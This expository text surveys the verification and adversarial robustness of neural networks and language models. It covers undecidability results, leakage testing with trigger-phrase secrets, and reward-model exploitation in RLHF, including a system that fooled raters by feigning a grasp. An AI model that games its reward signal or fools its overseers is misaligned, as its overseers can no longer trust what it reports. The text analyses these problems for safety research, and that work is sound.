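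Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that no program can correctly decide, for every transformer in a class that theorists often study, whether it accepts at least one text. In other words, the question is undecidable. Their proof uses the problem of whether tiles from a given set can be arranged so that all neighbours match, starting and ending with specified tiles. No program can solve this problem for every set of tiles. For any set, one can construct a transformer that accepts a text exactly when it spells out a valid arrangement. A program that could always tell whether such a transformer accepts anything would therefore solve the tiling problem.

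The result depends on inputs of unlimited length and on numerical precision that can grow with the input. Letting the precision grow only with the logarithm of the length is still enough for undecidability. The question becomes decidable if either length or precision has a fixed limit:

- With a limit on length, a program can try every text up to that length. The problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by the length limit itself.
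- With a fixed number of bits per value and position codes that repeat, one can shorten any very long accepted text without changing the model's answer. If the transformer accepts anything, it therefore accepts a text of at most exponential length, and a program needs to search only that far.

A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. For fixed precision with arbitrary position codes, the 2024 paper proves that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no method can be fast on every instance.

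These undecidability proofs used a simplified form of attention, which combines information only from the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that whether a transformer accepts any text is undecidable for softmax too, even with only two attention layers and no information about word order. The transformers in the proof count tokens and check whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, one could accept a text with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b" exactly when x² = 2y² + 1, which holds for three "a"s and two "b"s. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any text.

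Models that write out intermediate steps before answering are even more powerful. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers of this kind can carry out any computation if the number of steps is unlimited.

Every deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation, not undecidability. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. They showed that a small one can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with the size of the transformer, and that the shortest text it accepts can be correspondingly long. They also proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory a verifier needs grows exponentially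 with the size of the model.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) considers the more realistic case of prompts with a length limit, and examines whether any such prompt can make a model reveal protected information. Anyone can check whether a given prompt causes a leak by running the model on it. Deciding whether no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete for a model without randomness. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most experts believe is false, some models that never leak have no short proof that they never do.

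Some model designs make the problem easier. Feng and Stiller describe a type of transformer whose early layers each combine only a few neighbouring tokens, followed by a single attention head that covers the whole prompt. Because of how the tokens' contributions add up in this design, a program can find the worst prompt step by step, without trying every combination. The problem becomes co-NP-complete again with two layers that cover the whole prompt, even if each has only one head, and large language models typically have dozens of such layers.

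Attention is also difficult for existing verifiers. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), softmax is the main reason that transformers remain harder to verify than simpler networks. A verifier often has only a range for each attention score and must find the lowest value that a weighted sum of the softmax outputs can take. The paper's method computes this minimum exactly instead of estimating it, which tightens one step of the proof. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes research on verifying transformers as sparse.

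### Narrower claims that researchers can check

Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on language models should begin with simpler objectives that can be measured reliably. For image classifiers, attacks and certificates bound a model's true robustness from above and below, but for language models both are weak. Certificates don't scale to models of this size, and when the paper appeared in early 2025, automated attacks often did worse than human attackers. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on the perturbation, the test is faulty, because the attacker could substitute a different image. Attacks on language models often failed even without such a limit, so a failed attack was weak evidence that a model was safe.

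Their proposals include testing one type of harm at a time and choosing types that are easy to recognise, because a program can detect a slur far more reliably than it can judge whether an answer is harmful in general. They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. Researchers would then know in advance that a successful prompt exists and could measure how often different search methods find one.

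Feng and Stiller trained secrets into language models and defined a set of 4,096 prompts for each secret, small enough to test completely. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A tester who tried 256 prompts at random would have found no leak in 41% of these combinations on average. If only one of the 4,096 prompts reveals the secret, such a test misses it 94% of the time.

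In one of 48 cases, the verdict on the whole set depended on whether the program ran the prompts one at a time or in batches. Rerunning them one at a time reproduced every answer. Even a complete test is therefore valid only for the way the tester ran the model.

Schwinn and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. Deployed chatbots include input filters, output filters and monitoring, so a result about a model alone may not apply to them. Research on images concentrated for years on small changes to pixels, and models that resisted these changes still failed after simple changes of colour. People studying language models as the public uses them have also found weaknesses that automated attacks had missed. Because models improve quickly, results from a simplified setting may soon be out of date.

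Text also gives defenders an advantage that images don't. Early detectors for adversarial images had to find changes too small to see, but a model can often recognise a harmful request or answer by its meaning. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong experimental results for classifiers that do this. These classifiers were tested on chosen prompts, so the results show how often a filter works on similar prompts but don't guarantee that it works on others. The methods for estimating rare outputs have the same limit.

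## Whether a guarantee should cover every input or only plausible ones

Researchers who want guarantees for every input usually assume an attacker, while those who would accept guarantees for only plausible inputs often assume that nobody is trying to fool the system. How much of feature space a guarantee has to cover depends on who or what selects the inputs, and on how hard they search for one that makes the system fail.

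### The premises on each side

One reason to cover every input is that an attacker will look for the worst one, however rarely it would occur by chance. Conditions also change after deployment, so a model will receive inputs unlike any in its training data. And a list of plausible inputs is a guess that may be wrong.

The possibility of attack is a reason to cover the inputs that an attacker can submit and would gain from, which may be far fewer than all inputs. If a digit classifier labels an image of static "3", that matters only if the label does some harm. Changing conditions are a reason to cover more inputs, but not all of them. For example, a new camera changes the colours of the photographs a model receives, but it doesn't turn them into static.

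A guarantee that a model answers correctly on all plausible inputs depends on a guess about which inputs are plausible. Extending the guarantee to every input removes that guess but requires another, because someone must then define the right answer even for meaningless inputs such as static. Some properties avoid both guesses, such as the requirement that a program never print a certain password, which has a clear meaning for every input.

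Arguments for covering only plausible inputs often start with the boundary argument, which rules out just one kind of guarantee over every input. It doesn't apply to classifiers that may decline to answer, or to the password requirement, which doesn't compare neighbouring inputs.

Another premise is that many of the inputs a model fails on never occur. This is convincing for two images of static that get different labels, but less convincing for a loan application that hasn't been submitted yet only because nobody had a reason to invent it.

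Effort spent on unlikely inputs may also reduce protection against more likely ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this concern with the "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Judging by the PRBench results for small colour photographs, this would take about 20 attempts on average against the ordinary network, but only about six against the one trained on attacked images.

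Which network is better depends on how often it is attacked. If all errors are equally bad, the PRBench results imply that the network trained on attacked images is right more often only when the strongest attack produces more than about 19% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, which is worth using if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

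### Inputs that nobody selects

When nobody is trying to cause an error, the environment determines which inputs arrive, so a limit on the failure rate is a sensible goal. Failures on inputs that never arise do no harm. If a failure could kill someone, the rate must be much lower, but the guarantee can still be probabilistic.

Small balls around sampled photographs cover natural variation poorly. Gilmer and colleagues list situations a self-driving car must handle even without an attacker, such as stop signs that have blown over, junctions where the sign is missing, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. Slightly changing the pixels of an ordinary stop sign produces none of these. Detectors also miss some normal signs, so the car needs a control system that can handle a missed sign, whatever the cause.

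*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends describing natural conditions as explicitly as one would describe an attacker. The description should include the training and test distributions, how much the environment varies, sensor disturbances and how serious a failure would be. The paper counts unusual inputs as non-adversarial if the environment produces them. The same picture of a fallen sign can therefore belong to either category, depending on whether a storm knocked the sign down more or less at random or an attacker picked it because it stood at the most dangerous junction.

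### Attackers with limits

Most attackers can't submit every possible input, but they are rarely limited to small changes to a randomly chosen photograph. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives an input drawn from the data distribution and may move it by at most ε. The table gives Gilmer and colleagues' alternatives.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
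|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch the entrance |
| Any input that does a certain job | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
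| Anything at all | A thief's attempts to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind an obviously cropped picture. Knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to make a car miss it than calculating a subtle pattern of stickers, and it always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

In many of these cases, the attacker's purpose limits which inputs are possible, but that limit is hard to write as a rule for a verifier. For example, no simple formula can determine whether a program still steals passwords after its author has rewritten it.

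Robustness to small changes may also give no protection against other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading robust digit classifier of the time, trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It failed on every image when they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of each change. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, repeating this until the classifier made a mistake. This took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the model's parameters or training data.

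It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attack method that doesn't depend on the model produces inputs with a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the attacker studies the finished model and adapts to it, the defender has no fixed distribution to sample from.

Ian Goodfellow, a member of the team, disagreed with the paper's suggestion that a model should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the inputs available to the attacker. He argued that volume is usually irrelevant, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, reuse them and transfer them to other models. One simple attack changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the model's loss. It produces only one altered image per original, so these images fill no volume, yet most undefended models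 are very likely to misclassify them.

Later work has largely agreed that research should start from realistic attackers. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that existing research doesn't support relying on certified defences in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a deployed system that needs to change only a few bytes of a file. This complicates the criticism of focusing on small changes. Malware authors don't have to keep their changes small, but a small change can be the easiest option. The paper recommends judging defences by how much harder they make attacks, and a defence against small changes would make this kind of attack harder.

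Keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection against attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that attackers rarely have access to a deployed model's parameters. But they can train a substitute, typically on the same dataset, find inputs that fool it, and submit those inputs to the real system.

### Attackers who can submit anything

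A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera, and a chatbot user can type any text. A guarantee that covers only plausible inputs is of little use against an attacker, who has no reason to limit himself to them. The guarantee should cover everything the attacker can submit, but it can rule out just a single harmful outcome. For example, the phone must stay locked for anything except its owner's face. It may sometimes refuse its owner too, which leaves room for a margin between the faces it accepts and those it must reject.

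Even if nobody can prove such a guarantee, limiting the number of attempts can help. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban users the first time they try to upload a prohibited image. If each attempt has the same chance of success and half of all attackers succeed within six attempts, as in the experiment with random lines, an attacker has about an 11% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 90% chance with 20. This protection is much weaker if attackers can practise on a substitute model first.

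### Systems that search for errors

Training can find a model's errors without anyone looking for them. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Since people can't rate every answer, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model, called the policy, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, this training makes the policy give that kind of answer more often.

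Suppose one answer in a million gets a far higher score than it deserves. A tester who checks 10,000 random answers has a 99% chance of missing the problem. A program that generates five million answers and keeps the one with the highest score has a 99% chance of choosing an overrated one. Training can find such answers with fewer attempts, because it moves the policy towards higher scores step by step.

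FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this problem threatens many plans for making advanced AI safe. These plans use one AI system, the helper, to train or check another, the main system. FAR.AI considers the risk high when the helper's scores guide the main system's training, as a reward model's do, and lower when the main system only imitates examples or the helper only inspects the finished system. But if an expensive system fails inspection, its developer will probably adjust the training and try again. After enough attempts, a system may pass because of an error in the inspection.

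According to FAR.AI, reward models gave high scores to gibberish even when developers kept updating them with new ratings. FAR.AI argues that greater ability doesn't remove such weaknesses, citing its work on the Go program KataGo. It trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any person. A later opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. FAR.AI acknowledges that results from Go may not apply elsewhere.

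Developers reduce the exploitation of reward models by penalising the policy for moving away from the original language model. Training then maximises

average score − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the original model, KL is the relative entropy between them and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its score. Suppose overrated answers have a total probability of one in a million under π₀ and score 10 points more than all other answers. With β = 1, they make up about 2% of the trained policy's answers. With β = 0.5, they make up 99.8%. A strong enough penalty means that the reward model can be wrong about answers the original model would almost never give, as long as it doesn't overrate them by too much.

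Some AI safety researchers conclude that a reward model needs to be right only about the answers that the policy gives now or might soon give, not about every possible answer. If people keep rating new answers, they can correct each error as the policy begins to exploit it. With a weak reward model, people then have to rate more answers, but the result isn't ruined. These researchers also expect larger models to learn from fewer ratings.

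This process fails if the policy finds errors faster than people can correct them. If each rating fixes only one error, the number of ratings needed could be enormous. Adversarial training corrects image networks in a similar way, but attacks on them still often succeed. More ratings also don't help if the policy's behaviour fools the raters. FAR.AI mentions a system that learned to look as if it was grasping an object without doing so.

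In a related dispute about systems that plan, some argue that if a system searches for ways around its own safety rules, its designers have already failed, so making the rules withstand that search would miss the point. But a system can search this way without a hostile motive. Suppose developers train a system to produce diamonds, and its learned measure of success scores an imitation that never appeared in training as highly as a real diamond. A planner that compares a huge number of plans and picks the highest-scoring one may well choose the imitation, because it is easier to make in large quantities. Others object that such a system would aim to make diamonds, not to get high scores, so it would build on methods that had produced diamonds before and have no reason to look for flaws in its measure of success.

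Whether a guarantee should cover every input or only plausible ones depends on how the system searches. If it ranks every plan it can generate by score, the measure of success must work for almost all of those plans, but if it makes small changes to familiar plans, the measure only has to work near them. Two systems with the same measure of success may therefore need guarantees over very different sets of inputs.

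### Ruling out only catastrophes

A guarantee over a wide range of inputs is more realistic if it rules out only the most serious failures. Some AI safety researchers would accept incompetent behaviour on strange inputs, as long as the system never uses its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

One method is to train an adversary to search for inputs that lead to catastrophic behaviour, then retrain the system on the inputs it finds. But if each failure takes twice as much computing power to find as the one before, using a thousand times more computing power will uncover only about ten more failures.

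A verifier could in principle cover every input, but it would need a definition of catastrophe that applies to all of them, and nobody can write one down. A slow but trusted model of a human judge could replace the definition, and verification would then transfer the slow model's reliability to a faster one. Critics expect this to take a great deal of computation, because a worst-case proof may require many more judgements than training does. The amount might be manageable if the requirement is easy to meet and the system meets it by a wide margin.

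FAR.AI also sets a modest standard. It would consider adversarial robustness solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick them into giving away 10% more in a trade. In 2023, it estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a vast scale), a 45% chance of solving it later, and a 35% chance of never solving it. Under this definition, a system could count as robust merely because nobody able to exploit it tries to. FAR.AI is most interested in alignment methods that work even when the helpers have exploitable errors.

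### Inputs that nobody can find in time

A worst-case guarantee fails if a single adversarial example exists, but an attacker with limited computing power may be unable to find it.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, construct classification problems in which adversarial examples exist but no attacker can find them in a reasonable time. They start with a classifier that is usually right but easy to fool, and attach two things to each input x:

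- a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check;
- the public key for checking it, in an error-correcting code that prevents small changes from turning it into a different key.

The new classifier gives the old one's answer if the signature is valid for x, and otherwise gives no answer. To fool it, an attacker must change x and forge a signature for the new version. With unlimited time, the attacker could try every possible signature, and because signatures are short, the forged input would differ only slightly from the original. But a 256-bit signature has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try, so a realistic attacker's chance of success is close to the old classifier's ordinary error rate.

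In a second construction, the classifier must always answer. Realistic attackers almost never succeed against it, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time.

These problems are artificial, because something has to sign each input before an attacker can change it. A camera could sign its photographs, but an attacker could still put stickers on a stop sign before the camera photographs it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational limits can protect ordinary image classifiers.

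The defender's computing power is limited too. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, describe a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but a large class of learning algorithms can't find it in a reasonable time. The data looks like a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, except in a few hidden directions where the two classes are far apart. Many simple statistics, such as averages and correlations, are the same in these directions as in the rest of the cloud, so they don't reveal which directions separate the classes. A simple linear rule can classify unaltered inputs, but it isn't robust.

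The proof covers algorithms that learn through statistical queries, which ask for the average of some quantity over the data and receive a slightly inaccurate answer. Most standard training methods work this way. Bubeck and colleagues prove that such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if the answers are extremely precise. They do not prove this for methods that compare individual examples, although they expect the task to be hard for such methods too.

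In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result still holds when the only question is whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example near a given input. They also prove that deciding whether any choice of parameters makes the network robust at that input is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that most experts believe contains harder problems. An attacker needs to find only one adversarial example, while a defender must find parameters that allow none, and checking even one set of parameters means ruling out every possible attack.

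The defender can reverse this disadvantage by checking each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, searches for an adversarial example around the input it receives and declines to answer if it finds one. If an attacker moves x to a differently labeled point x′ within the radius, then x is also within the radius of x′. An exact search around x′ therefore always finds a point with a different label, and the attack fails. The defender's search is NP-hard, while an attacker who may use a larger radius must solve a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem.

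Exact searches for the nearest adversarial example are too slow for large networks. On small networks, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, seven fast attacks together overestimated the distance to that example by only about 2% to 5% on average. Such an estimate is accurate enough for a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that no closer adversarial example exists. The general problem is NP-complete, but the complexity results concern only the hardest cases, and attacks on ordinary networks often succeed quickly.

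Results about computational difficulty usually depend on unproved assumptions. One well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n), omitting a constant in the exponent and some smaller factors. None of the three results above depends on the hypothesis.

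| Result | Assumption | If P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: attackers can't find adversarial examples | Some functions are easy to compute but extremely hard to invert | Fails, because no such functions exist |
| Bubeck and colleagues: learners can't find a robust classifier | The learner uses only statistical queries | Still holds for statistical queries |
| Marro and Lombardi: defence is harder than attack | NP and Σ₂ᴾ are different | The gap disappears |

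Garg and colleagues' assumption comes closest to the refuted hypothesis. To keep the signatures short, they assume that inverting certain functions takes exponential time. The new algorithm rules this out for functions that a standard theoretical computer can evaluate in linear time, but not for functions that take longer to evaluate. Their construction would also work under the weaker assumption that inversion takes time 2^(n^c) for some c above zero, and the new algorithm is slower than 2^(n^c) for every c below 1.

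Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If inputs are easy to generate and limits on computing power make attacks less successful, then some problems in NP are hard on average, so P and NP differ. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a later post on the same blog, confirms that P versus NP was still open in November 2026.

The refutation is also unlikely to speed up attacks or verifiers. Ignoring the constant, n log log n/√log n is about 0.97n for a million variables, so the algorithm hardly improves on trying every combination. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the November post, predicts that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving such problems.
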